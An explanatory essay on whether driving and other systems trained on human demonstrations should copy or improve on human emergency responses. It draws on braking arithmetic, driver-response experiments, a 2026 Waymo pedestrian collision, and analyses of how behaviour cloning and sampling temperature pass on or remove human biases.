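# Should systems trained on human behaviour copy human emergency responses or improve on them?

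## The question and three ways to train a system

Many cars, robots and computer programs now learn what to do from records of what people did. A driving system may learn from months of ordinary driving, a robot arm from a person who guided it through a task, and a language model from text and code that people wrote. This works well where people do well, but people tend to respond to sudden danger late, sometimes too weakly and sometimes in the wrong direction. A system trained on their behaviour may learn those faults along with the skill.

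An *emergency response* is what a person or system does once harm is imminent and there is little time to choose. A system's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the system observes into what it does. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, which engineers use as training data. Anyone who trains a policy on demonstrations has to decide whether the policy should copy the emergency responses in them or improve on those responses. Both "copy" and "improve" have several meanings, which a single hypothetical collision can distinguish.

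### A pedestrian at 20 metres

A car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. The *time to collision*, meaning the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction, is 20/13.4, or about 1.5 s. Whoever or whatever is driving loses some time *t* at full speed and then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. That leaves 20 − 13.4*t* metres for braking, and the speed at impact *v* follows from

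$$v^2 = 13.4^2 - 2a\,(20 - 13.4\,t)$$

If the right-hand side comes out at zero or below, the car stops in time. With a delay of 1.0 s the car covers 13.4 m before it slows at all. Braking at 4 m/s² over the remaining 6.6 m takes 53 off a starting value of 180, and the square root of what is left is 11.3 m/s. The other combinations work the same way:

| Delay | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
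| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | hits at 11.3 m/s (25 mph) | hits at 8.6 m/s (19 mph) |
| 0.2 s | hits at 6.4 m/s (14 mph) | stops about 6 m short |

Delay and weak braking are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. At 4 m/s² the car needs 22.4 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian even with no delay. After a delay of 1.0 s it would need 13.6 m/s² to stop, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. The faults also compound, because a shorter delay leaves more distance for braking, and each metre of braking removes twice as much kinetic energy at 8 m/s² as at 4. Green argues in *Driver Reaction Time* that people who reconstruct accidents can do little with a reaction time unless they also have a deceleration, because stopping depends on both and drivers often trade one against the other.

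The differences in the table mean large differences in injury risk. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts a pedestrian's risk of serious injury from a car of median height at 9% at 15 mph and 52% at 35 mph. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade outlet, gives the study's figure for 20 mph as 18%. So the fast but weak response carries roughly half the risk of the slow but strong one.

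The slow row is, if anything, too favourable to human drivers. The highway design guidelines in National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025) give a response time of 1.6 s for drivers who meet an unexpected but clearly visible obstacle, with mean braking of 5.4 m/s² on a good surface. This car travels 21.4 m in 1.6 s, so it would reach the pedestrian before the driver touched the brake.

The fast row is also too optimistic for some machines. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, an open *vision-language-action model* (a vision and language model adapted to output movements, here a path for a car). It took 717 ms to compute one plan. With that delay alone, the car that comes to a full stop in the table would instead crash at about 3.6 m/s. Li and colleagues cut the time to 151 ms by reusing work between video frames and taking several other shortcuts, and *Alpamayo-R1*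 (2025) reports 99 ms for an earlier model in the same family. These times cover only computation, and brakes also need time to build up force.

For *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, Taylor (2024) drove ten production cars, built between 2019 and 2022, on a test track at a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind a fence, and left the braking to the car. The median time from when half the dummy was visible to full braking was 1.17 s. In 12 of 207 runs, all in two of the cars, the system did nothing. In the worked case, a car with the median response would hit the pedestrian at roughly 9 m/s, about the same speed as for the slow human who brakes hard.

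### Three ways to learn from the record

Suppose we have a recording of the worst case in the table, in which a driver did nothing for 1.0 s, then braked at 4 m/s² and hit the pedestrian at 11.3 m/s. What a system learns from that recording depends on how engineers train it.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to do what the demonstrations show. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, predicts the recorded action from the recorded situation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, write the quantity to maximise as

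$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi(a|s)]$$

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, 𝒟 the set of demonstrations and π the policy. In words: adjust the network until it gives high probability to whatever the person did. No term in the expression refers to what happened next. From this record, a cloned policy learns to hold its speed for a second and then brake at half strength, and the closer it comes to doing so the better it scores. The collision counts for nothing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the assumption that would make this sensible, which is that an expert produced the data.

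*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to increase a numerical score for its results, called the *reward*, normally by having it act and scoring what follows. *Offline reinforcement learning* does this from a fixed set of recordings, with no new trials during training. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines success as the largest possible total reward once the policy is in use, so a policy can succeed without resembling the people in the recordings. Here the slow, weak response is an example with a low reward, and training moves the policy toward the earlier or harder braking that scored better in other recordings. If nobody in the data braked at 8 m/s² in a comparable situation, the method has to estimate what would have happened, because it cannot try the action.

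An *explicit objective* is a goal that designers write down as a reward, a cost or a rule, instead of taking it from what people did. When engineers train a policy toward such an objective in a simulator, they need only the starting conditions from the record, such as a car at 13.4 m/s and a pedestrian 20 m away. The policy can then try thousands of responses, and training doesn't favour the one the driver chose.

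The objective can be very simple. Lu and colleagues used the collision term min(*d* − 1, 0), where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. It is zero when the gap exceeds a metre and falls to −1 at contact. In the pedestrian case, the same term would be −1 at contact whether the car arrived at 11.3 m/s or 6.4 m/s, so designers who care about impact speed have to add it to the objective.

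These categories overlap in practice. The reward in offline reinforcement learning is often an explicit objective, and engineers combine imitation with both. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo, the robotaxi company, on 30 million examples of expert driving that contained no real collisions. They found imitation alone insufficient and added a penalty for overlapping with other road users. Lu and colleagues, also at Waymo, maximised a weighted sum of reward and imitation. The useful distinction is where a policy gets its information about consequences. Behaviour cloning provides none, offline reinforcement learning provides recorded outcomes, and training in a simulator provides as many outcomes as the engineers choose to generate, though their accuracy depends on the simulator.

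### What "reproduce" and "improve" can mean

Reproducing the driver's response could mean reproducing the *action*, which was to wait 1.0 s and then brake at 4 m/s². It could also mean reproducing the *aim*. The driver was presumably trying not to hit anyone, so a car that stops 6 m short achieves that aim even though it responds very differently. Or it could mean reproducing the *level of safety*, so that over many trips the system's collisions are no more frequent or severe than those of human drivers.

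That last standard, which only requires matching human safety, lets a designer use the quicker response to drive faster. A car with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 8 m/s² could approach the same pedestrian at 19.6 m/s (44 mph) and hit at the same 11.3 m/s. It would be as safe as the slow driver in this one event, but its driving would not be humanlike.

"Improve" is just as ambiguous. The table shows only *faster and stronger execution*, the same manoeuvre done sooner and harder.

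A *different choice of manoeuvre* might do better, such as steering around the pedestrian, but this also depends on the delay. If the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and we ignore the time it needs to begin turning, then with a delay of 0.2 s it can move about 4 m to the side before it reaches the pedestrian, which is more than a lane's width. With a delay of 1.0 s it can move only 0.6 m. Steering can also go wrong in more ways than braking, since the next lane may hold a lorry or a cyclist.

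The remaining possibility is *avoiding the emergency earlier*. With the same emergency response as before, a delay of 1.0 s and braking of 4 m/s², the driver can stop within the 20 m if the approach speed is lowered to 9.2 m/s (just under 21 mph).

A real collision divided people along this line. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison is about execution, and it takes the car's initial speed and position on the road as given.

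Federal investigators asked about what happened before the crash. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation by NHTSA, the regulator, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and says the investigation will examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution". The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The car was under the limit where it struck the child, but the same speed would have been over the limit in the 15 mph zone.

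Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Koopman and Waymo can both be right, because a car may make an emergency stop better than any human and still get into emergencies that a cautious human would have avoided. A comparison that starts when the child appears leaves out whether the emergency was avoidable.

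### Reflexes and deadlines

In remarks like Koopman's, "reflexes" has its everyday meaning of quick responses. In physiology, a reflex is an involuntary response along a set nerve pathway, and it is far quicker than a driver's use of the brake pedal. The review *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* gives response times for an arm that is suddenly displaced. The spinal reflex arrives after 20 to 45 ms. A slower reflex, which partly involves the brain, follows at 50 to 100 ms, and voluntary reactions start at 100 ms at the earliest. A braking response that begins after a second is too slow to be either kind of reflex by at least a factor of ten.

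Drivers spend most of that second seeing and deciding. Green divides the response to a surprise, such as a pedestrian crossing close ahead, into about 1.2 s of perception and decision and 0.3 s of moving the foot. In the first part, the driver has to notice a shape, recognise a person, work out that their paths will cross and pick a response. Braking is a learned action that practice has made fast. Drivers also have built-in tendencies, such as turning away from whatever is approaching, which can be the wrong way to turn.

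The timing also varies. The National Academies guidelines warn against treating response time as "a fixed human attribute". *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of road users' behaviour, describes responses that come once enough evidence has built up, for instance from how quickly an obstacle grows in the driver's view. In real near misses, a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than the human drivers did.

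The 1.0 s in the worked case therefore stands in for a delay that varies. A policy that copies people learns how the timing of braking depends on the way a scene develops. That timing includes the time a driver needs to move a foot from one pedal to the other, which the car does not need.

Delay matters much less for a *software agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools. Such an agent rarely faces a physical deadline, because a file it is about to delete will still be there in a minute. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, note that these agents train on work such as coding and computer use, where the environment stays still until they act. They tested a small model that had learned two arcade games in versions that paused while it reasoned. When the games kept running instead, the model lost at least 97%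 of its score at the fastest setting.

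## What drivers do when a crash is imminent

The driver in the worked case waited a second, braked at half strength and never turned the wheel. Researchers have tested how typical that is since the 1960s by staging emergencies for ordinary drivers in simulators and on test tracks. They give people some unrelated task, let them drive uneventfully for ten minutes or so, and then put something in their way. The surprise works only once, so the most useful studies take a single response from each person. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers faced eight emergencies each and collided markedly more often in the first than in the other seven.

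### A car pulls out from the right

Lechner and Malaterre's 1991 experiment, which McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000) describe in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, is one of the best known. Forty-nine people drove the Daimler-Benz simulator at 90 to 100 km/h, believing they were just getting used to the controls. At a crossroads, a car pulled out from a stop sign on the right when the driver was 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 s from the collision point, and then stopped across the driver's lane.

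These drivers reacted quickly, taking an average of 0.8 s to come off the accelerator or start steering and 1 s to press the brake. Even so, 39 of the 49 (80%) hit the car. Of the other ten, six avoided it by braking, three by swerving and one by doing both.

Lechner and Malaterre calculated that cutting reaction times by a quarter would not have let any more of the drivers who relied on braking stop in time, and that two-thirds of those who braked and collided would have had to start braking before the other car moved. By contrast, 57% of the drivers who collided could have avoided the car by swerving. But 88% of all the drivers braked, usually hard enough to lock the wheels, and a car with locked front wheels goes straight on however the driver steers. Antilock brakes, which release and reapply the pressure so that the wheels keep turning, might have saved another seven drivers without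 any change in their behaviour.

What drivers did depended on how much time they had. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary, drivers with little time tended to swerve in front of the other car, in the direction it was moving, without braking. Those with more time tended to brake, or to brake and then steer behind it. McGehee and colleagues interpret this as drivers steering for the biggest gap, which is sensible if the other car keeps moving.

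NHTSA used a similar scenario to investigate a puzzle about antilock brakes. Cars with them were in 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes where a single car ran off the road. One theory was that panicking drivers had also wrenched the wheel before antilock brakes, but locked tyres had made this harmless.

McGehee and colleagues tested 120 drivers in the Iowa Driving Simulator. A car pulled out from the right when the driver was 2.5 or 3.0 s away, then stopped partway into the lane. Every driver both braked and steered, and 79% braked first. On average, they released the accelerator after 0.97 s, reached the brake after 1.14 s and began to steer after 1.65 s. Of the drivers given 2.5 s, 60% crashed, compared with 10% of those given 3.0 s. The extra half second made a far bigger difference than antilock brakes did (31% crashed with them and 43% without).

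Some drivers did steer too much, and six turned the wheel hard enough to make the car spin. But the results didn't support the theory. Drivers with conventional brakes turned the wheel further, by 192° on average against 125° for those with antilock brakes, and 4 of 40 left the road completely, compared with 4 of 80 with antilock brakes.

The agency then repeated the scenario with real cars and a life-size foam car on a cable. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3* (Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues, 2003) reports on 192 drivers on dry pavement and 53 on wet. Drivers first reacted after 1.17 s on dry pavement and 1.09 s on wet, close to the simulator result. Again nearly everyone braked and steered, and of those who did, 39% crashed on dry pavement and 71% on wet. More than a quarter of all the drivers steered one way and then the other before they reached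 the foam car.

The size of the steering response did not carry over. Drivers turned the wheel an average of 53° on dry pavement and 74° on wet pavement to get around the foam car, compared with 148° in the simulator. Differences between the cars and speeds may explain part of this gap, but it is a reason to trust simulators more for when people respond than for how sharply they steer.

### Braking too gently

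A driver who brakes promptly can still brake badly. For *Active Safety Experiments with Common Drivers*, Perron, Kassaagi and Brissart, from a joint laboratory of the French carmakers, tested 228 people, half in a simulator and half on a track. On the track, each person followed a car towing a trailer at 70 km/h. When the gap was 17 m, the trailer detached and braked at 7 m/s².

All the drivers braked. Across the two experiments, however, half never pressed hard enough to trigger the antilock system, and half had an average deceleration below 7 m/s² when the car could reach 9. For 85% of drivers, the pedal's travel or force levelled off on the way to maximum braking. The median time to reach the pedal on the track was 1.06 s, but the median time to maximum deceleration was 1.7 s.

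Braking at 9 m/s² instead of 7 m/s² can decide whether the car hits the trailer. At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), the trailer needs 27 m to stop, so the following driver has 44 m including the gap. A delay of 1.06 s before braking uses up 20.6 m. If the car then brakes at 9 m/s², it needs another 21 m and stops about 2 m short of the trailer. At 7 m/s², it hits the trailer at about 7 m/s (16 mph). Both results are optimistic because they assume that the car reaches the chosen deceleration the instant the driver's foot touches the pedal.

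Studies differ on how common weak braking is. Unlike the drivers in the French study, 96% of those in the Iowa simulator braked hard enough to lock the wheels or trigger the antilock system. Perron and colleagues found that people press the brake harder in a fixed simulator than on a track because they don't feel the car slowing, but the Iowa simulator moved, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. The Iowa emergency may have looked worse. Evidence from recordings of real rear-end conflicts, which Johnson and colleagues also review, fits this explanation, since drivers braked harder when the situation was more urgent. In a 1990 Japanese simulator study that McGehee and colleagues describe, a pedestrian ran out 40 m ahead of 32 drivers travelling at about 80 km/h. Eighteen braked hard, seven braked lightly and seven did not brake at all.

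Carmakers responded to hesitant braking with *brake assist*. The system detects when a driver is trying to make an emergency stop, usually from how fast the pedal goes down, and supplies the rest of the braking force. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in production cars in 1996, after seeing the same hesitation in its own simulator tests. Perron and colleagues compared pedal speeds in emergencies with those in normal driving to provide data for setting the trigger. They estimated that brake assist would have prevented up to 30 to 40% of the collisions in their experiments and cut the impact speed by more than 15 km/h in another 30%.

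Those figures assume that the system recognises every emergency, but any threshold on pedal speed will miss some emergencies or trigger when there is none, because some people brake fast in ordinary traffic and others press slowly in a crisis. Perron and colleagues also advised leaving the driver some control. Everyone who swerved partly released the brake while doing so, which frees tyre grip for turning, and a system that held full braking would have prevented that.

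Brake assist is an early and very limited departure from human behaviour. The driver still decides whether and when to brake, and the system changes only the force. Braking earlier offered a bigger gain. The estimate rose to more than 70% of crashes avoided if the brakes had come on when drivers lifted off the accelerator, about 0.3 s before they reached the brake.

### Brake or swerve

In the same French experiments, 85% of the drivers who swerved avoided the crash, compared with 20% of those who only braked. These figures may overstate the benefit of swerving, because nobody assigned drivers to swerve, and those who did may have noticed the danger sooner or had more room.

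Higher speeds favour swerving over braking, provided there is clear space to move into, because a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the length of road it covers during a swerve grows only in proportion to speed. With braking at 8 m/s² and a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², shifting 2 m to the side takes less road than stopping once the car is above about 14 m/s (32 mph).

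*Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) examined 286 events in real traffic in which a driver was closing on a vehicle ahead. The events came from a large US project that had put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. In 255 events the driver only braked, and in 31 the driver also steered into another lane. Reviewers who watched the videos judged that an escape path was feasible in 180 events. Even if all 31 drivers who steered were among these, the other 149 stayed in their lane when they had a feasible escape path.

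Those 149 shouldn't be counted as mistakes, because only 8 of the 286 events were crashes, so braking in lane was nearly always enough. The sample can't give a success rate for braking, since near-crashes are by definition events that ended without a crash. Crash records have the opposite problem because they leave out everyone who braked and stopped in time, so researchers who use them will tend to find that braking is overused.

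Sarkar and colleagues also trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a driver would steer. The inputs that mattered most were the time to collision when the driver reacted, the time to collision when the threat first became visible, and whether an escape path existed. The reported accuracy of 96% is probably too high. They had duplicated the rare steering events to balance the data. Their scores are possible only if the test set had at least 70 steering events, but drivers had steered in only 31 cases. Copies of the same events must therefore have been in both the training and the test data.

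Drivers don't always prefer braking to steering. In a 1993 field study that McGehee and colleagues review, a large yellow barrel rolled towards the road about 200 feet ahead of people driving their own cars at 40 mph. Of 116 drivers, 36% only steered, 43% braked and steered, and 8% only braked.

### An oncoming car drifts across

All these scenarios have an obstacle whose next move is fairly easy to guess, or that doesn't move at all. Johnson and colleagues, from Waymo and the University of Leeds, chose one where it is hard to guess. Their 64 participants drove a fixed simulator on the left-hand side of a two-lane suburban road, at 40 mph. After about 13 minutes an oncoming car, also at 40 mph, began to drift across the centre line, on course to hit them 5.15 s later if they did nothing. Each person met this once, in one of three variants:

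| Path of the oncoming car | Where a gap opened | Drivers who avoided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steep: carried on across the lane to the participant's left | To the right, by the road centre | 19 of 21 |
| Medium: came down the middle of the participant's lane | Nowhere clearly | 3 of 22 |
| Shallow: stayed near the centre line | To the left, by the kerb | 20 of 21 |

Drivers had the same amount of time in all three variants, so time cannot explain why 86% crashed in one and under 10% in the others. In the steep variant, all but one of the drivers steered right, typically after braking. In the shallow variant, about 80% steered left and only about 20% braked. Drivers steered into the gap even when that meant steering the opposite way to the intruding car, which some earlier researchers thought drivers were reluctant to do.

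In the medium variant, roughly equal numbers of drivers began by braking, by steering left and by steering right, and many of those who first steered left then steered right. The three who avoided the car all steered right without braking, but two of them ran off the edge of the road as they straightened out. Only one of the 22 drivers avoided the car and stayed on the road.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about where the other car would go. To make this precise, they computed every position the oncoming car could reach over the next 4 s, given limits on its acceleration and steering, and removed those from the positions the participant could reach. The remaining positions were safe whatever the other driver did. In the steep and shallow variants, this safe area vanished as the car crossed the line and then reappeared on one side, but in the medium variant it did not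 reappear.

Participants took 3.5 to 4 s to brake or steer, several times longer than Lechner and Malaterre's drivers. They steered soonest in the shallow variant, where the safe area reappeared earliest, so some of the apparent slowness may be people waiting to see which way is open.

There is reason to be cautious about these results, partly because the simulator was basic and had a single monitor. The variants also differ in more than certainty, because a car in the middle of the lane leaves less room on either side and a driver has to move further to clear it. Finally, the safe area depends on the analysts' assumption that the intruding car might turn back to its own lane but would not veer further across. Without that assumption, the gap in the shallow variant opens much later.

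### When a response counts as a bias

A *shared bias* is an error that most people make in the same direction. Several researchers have claimed to find one in emergency steering. In a 2019 simulator study by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan, an oncoming car cut into the driver's lane and continued across it. Every driver who steered in the opposite direction to the car's movement across the lane avoided it, while those who only braked or steered in the same direction typically crashed. The researchers attributed steering in the same direction to an automatic habit, and researchers in similar studies have called it "irrational" or "swerving into danger".

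Johnson and colleagues reply that this is *hindsight bias*, judging a decision by an outcome nobody could have known at the time. The car in the 2019 study kept going because the experimenters had programmed it to. If it had turned back into its own lane, steering the same way would have avoided a crash and steering the opposite way would have caused one. In their own medium variant, likewise, a returning car would have hit the three successful drivers and missed several of the others.

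Lechner and Malaterre had already calculated what would have happened if the car in their experiment had driven on across the junction instead of stopping. Sixteen drivers who braked and hit it would have missed it, while three who escaped by swerving in front of it would have been struck lightly. With the same responses, 23 of the 49 drivers would have escaped instead of 10.

A better test uses only the information available at the time. Let *q* be the probability, given what the driver can see, that the intruding car will return to its own lane. Steering the same way as the car fails if it carries on, with harm *H*ₛ, and steering the opposite way fails if it returns, with harm *H*ₒ. Steering the same way is then the better choice when (1 − *q*)*H*ₛ < *q* *H*ₒ, or

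$$q > \frac{H_s}{H_s + H_o}$$

If the two crashes would be equally bad, that means a probability above one half. If steering the opposite way risks a crash twice as bad, for instance because it takes the car into the oncoming lane, a probability above one third is enough. A response counts as a fault when another response available to the driver had a lower expected harm. It counts as a shared bias when most people depart from the better response in the same direction.

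By this standard the case against same-way steering is unproven. Proving it would require knowing how often drivers who stray across the line in real traffic go back, and these experiments decide in advance whether the other car does. Defending same-way steering also requires evidence that people expect the other car to return, because almost any response looks reasonable if the analyst may choose what the driver believed.

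Once a driver has decided to stop and nothing is close behind, braking hard is better than braking weakly, whatever the trailer does next. Steering with locked wheels cannot work, wherever the other car goes. The time spent moving a foot between pedals gives the driver no new information, but waiting to see which side opens up may be worth the lost distance.

The preference for braking over swerving is harder to judge. The best evidence that it is sometimes a fault comes from a 1987 track test, also in the review by McGehee and colleagues. The 77 drivers knew that something would happen, and a child-sized dummy shot out 114 feet ahead of them as they drove at 45 mph. There was no oncoming traffic, yet 27 drivers made no attempt to steer, and 25 of those failed to stop in time. Drivers do seem to know that they can still steer round an obstacle when it is too late to brake. In another experiment,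 twelve drivers pressed a button at the last moment they thought they could brake, or steer, to avoid an obstacle, and they correctly pressed it later for steering. But as McGehee and colleagues note, the drivers who braked in the track test may not have been sure where the dummy would end up.

Picking out the crashes in a set of driving records isn't enough to find the bad responses. Whether a response is bad also depends on who or what is driving. A car that can measure another vehicle's path sooner than a person can has less reason to wait, so a hesitation that was reasonable for a human driver may be a fault in the car.

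### Overconfidence acts earlier

Overconfidence is a different kind of error because it concerns what drivers believe about their own ability. It does most of its harm before the emergency, when they choose their speed and following distance. In the trailer test, the 17 m gap at 70 km/h was equal to 0.9 s. A driver following at two seconds could have taken the same 1.06 s to reach the brake, braked at only 5 m/s², and still stopped with about 7 m to spare.

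In Ola Svenson's classic 1981 survey, students in the United States and Sweden compared their driving with that of the others in their group. 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skilful half.

Critics have pointed out that most drivers can rate themselves better than average without anyone being irrational. One reason is that people disagree about what good driving is, so a cautious driver and a quick one can each be the better driver by their own standard. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra gave another reason in 2011. Suppose that half of all drivers are good and have a 5% chance of crashing in their first few years, and the other half are poor and have a 35% chance. Then 80% of drivers will have no crash, and each of them can correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half, because 59% of drivers without a crash are good.

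That defence works for everyday driving, where a clean record is some evidence of how well a person drives. It is much weaker for emergencies, because drivers rarely get to test themselves in one. Markkula (2015) notes in *Driver behavior models for evaluating automotive active safety* that a police-reported injury crash happens about once every 3 million km in the United States, which is 200 years of driving at 15,000 km a year. A little practice may raise drivers' confidence without improving their skill. In a 1996 Swedish experiment by Nils Petter Gregersen, learners who had trained to brake and swerve as skilfully as possible rated themselves higher than learners whose training stressed the limits of their ability, but did no better when tested.

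There is less evidence connecting overconfidence to actual crashes, and most of it is indirect. Markkula adopts a framework that lists overestimating one's own ability, or the vehicle's, as one of four routes into an accident, but the framework doesn't estimate how many crashes each route causes. In a Munich study, observers who did not know which taxis had antilock brakes rated the drivers who had them as significantly less cautious. The study shows that beliefs about the brakes can change how people drive, but it doesn't show overconfidence, because those drivers may have been right that their cars stopped better.

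The closest thing to a direct link comes from skid training in Norway, which Alf Glad's 1988 evaluation associated with more crashes among young men. Researchers have usually explained this by saying that the course raised the men's confidence more than their skill. That explanation fits Gregersen's result, but crash figures alone can't show what the men believed.

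## When copying passes on a bias and when it does not

Many of the drivers just described braked late or too gently. A policy trained on their driving may copy those faults, avoid some of them, or develop new ones that none of the drivers had. The outcome depends on how much the faults vary from driver to driver and on how the policy turns what it has learned into a single action.

### What cloning converges to

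Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the usual form of the behaviour cloning loss. For *n* recordings of *H* steps each, training looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}$$

This is the expression from Lu and colleagues with the sign reversed, so that lower is better.

To find the minimum, take one situation *s* that comes up many times, and let *p*(*a*|*s*) be the share of people who respond with action *a*. The average loss in that situation splits into two parts:

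$$\sum_a p(a|s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a|s)} = \sum_a p(a|s)\log\frac{1}{p(a|s)} + \sum_a p(a|s)\log\frac{p(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

Training can't change the first part, because it depends only on the people. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals *p*. The policy with the lowest loss therefore does everything people do, as often as they do it. If 30% of people brake lightly, that policy brakes lightly 30% of the time. A policy that always braked hard would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the light braking that some people did.

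Foster and colleagues prove that the gap between policy and demonstrator shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, when measured by squared Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour, but the demonstrator doesn't have to be good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists hesitation and overshot turns among the flaws that even a perfect copy will repeat.

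### A hundred drivers

Suppose 100 recorded drivers meet the same hazard, and the right response is to brake hard. Seventy do so, 10 brake lightly, 8 swerve into an occupied lane, 7 do nothing and 5 press the accelerator by mistake. A cloned policy that picks its actions at random, in the proportions it has learned, will brake hard 70% of the time and make each mistake as often as the drivers did. If engineers instead have the policy always take the most probable action, it will brake hard every time, which is better than the group it learned from.

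If 90 drivers in the group instead brake too lightly and 10 correctly brake hard, a policy that samples from what it has learned will brake too lightly 90% of the time. A policy that always takes the most common action will brake too lightly every time, because this rule removes scattered errors but always repeats an error that most drivers share.

Many models have a setting between these extremes, called the *temperature*. In its usual form, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, good responses in the first group rise from 70% to 95%, and light braking in the other group from 90% to 99%.

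The right action can be the most common response even when most drivers don't take it. If only 20 of 100 drivers brake hard, and the other 80 make ten different mistakes, eight drivers each, hard braking is still the most common response.

Braking varies continuously, though, so someone has to decide which responses count as the same. If 70 good drivers are spread evenly between 7 and 9 m/s², and 20 poor drivers all brake at between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², there are 35 good drivers per m/s² in their range and 50 poor drivers per m/s² in theirs. A policy that chooses the braking rate at the peak of the distribution will therefore copy the poor drivers, even though they are the minority.

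Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the favourable case on chess. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, if each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, the cloned distribution can't beat the best player it copies, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. Lowering the temperature removes this limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500.

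Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the 1000-rated model, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. The result is also somewhat encouraging for emergencies, which are rare moments when one bad choice decides the outcome.

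Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because stronger players don't differ enough from one another, and they found less variety of moves in the games of higher-rated groups. I think this evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only three models. Their measure of variety also only works for positions that many players reached, so it leaves out most of the middle game.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a language model on text from simulated experts describing an invented world, so that they could control what each expert got wrong. There were 100 experts, who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its likeliest answer, but stayed close to 20% when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues add that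 real people often share misconceptions, in which case choosing the likeliest answer, which works like a majority vote, may not help.

They describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The first works when people mostly write about what they know, so that better-informed people supply more of the examples on each topic. In driving, the opposite could happen, because people who follow too closely get into more emergencies and so probably supply more than their share of the recordings. The second is to combine knowledge that was spread across several experts. A policy that learned to brake hard for one kind of hazard might do the same for a kind that was not in its training data. But if the data show people braking gently for the second kind, the cloning loss pushes the policy towards gentle braking.

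Another option is to estimate how good each demonstrator is and learn mainly from the best. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tests this on demonstrators of known quality, and the results suggest that it gets harder when nearly all of them perform badly. The estimates were off by less than 0.004 when expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, they were off by around 0.1 on most tasks, about as much as the expertise itself, and tended to be too high. A later training stage corrected most of the resulting wrong labels.

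### Averaging two good manoeuvres into a bad one

A policy can also do something that nobody in the data did. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, and half the drivers swerve 2 m to the left and half swerve 2 m to the right. Engineers train a policy to output a single sideways position, with the squared distance from the recorded position as the loss. If the policy always goes left, its loss is 0 for half the drivers and 4² = 16 for the other half, which averages 8. If it drives straight on, it is 2 m from every recorded position, so its average loss is 2² = 4. Squared error is lowest at the mean of the recorded positions, so the policy learns to drive straight into the obstacle.

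Driving systems from around 2023 did average in this way, but over speeds. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, by Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, studied policies that learned from an automated expert in the CARLA driving simulator. The expert only ever aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. TransFuser, a policy that output a single plan, used speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

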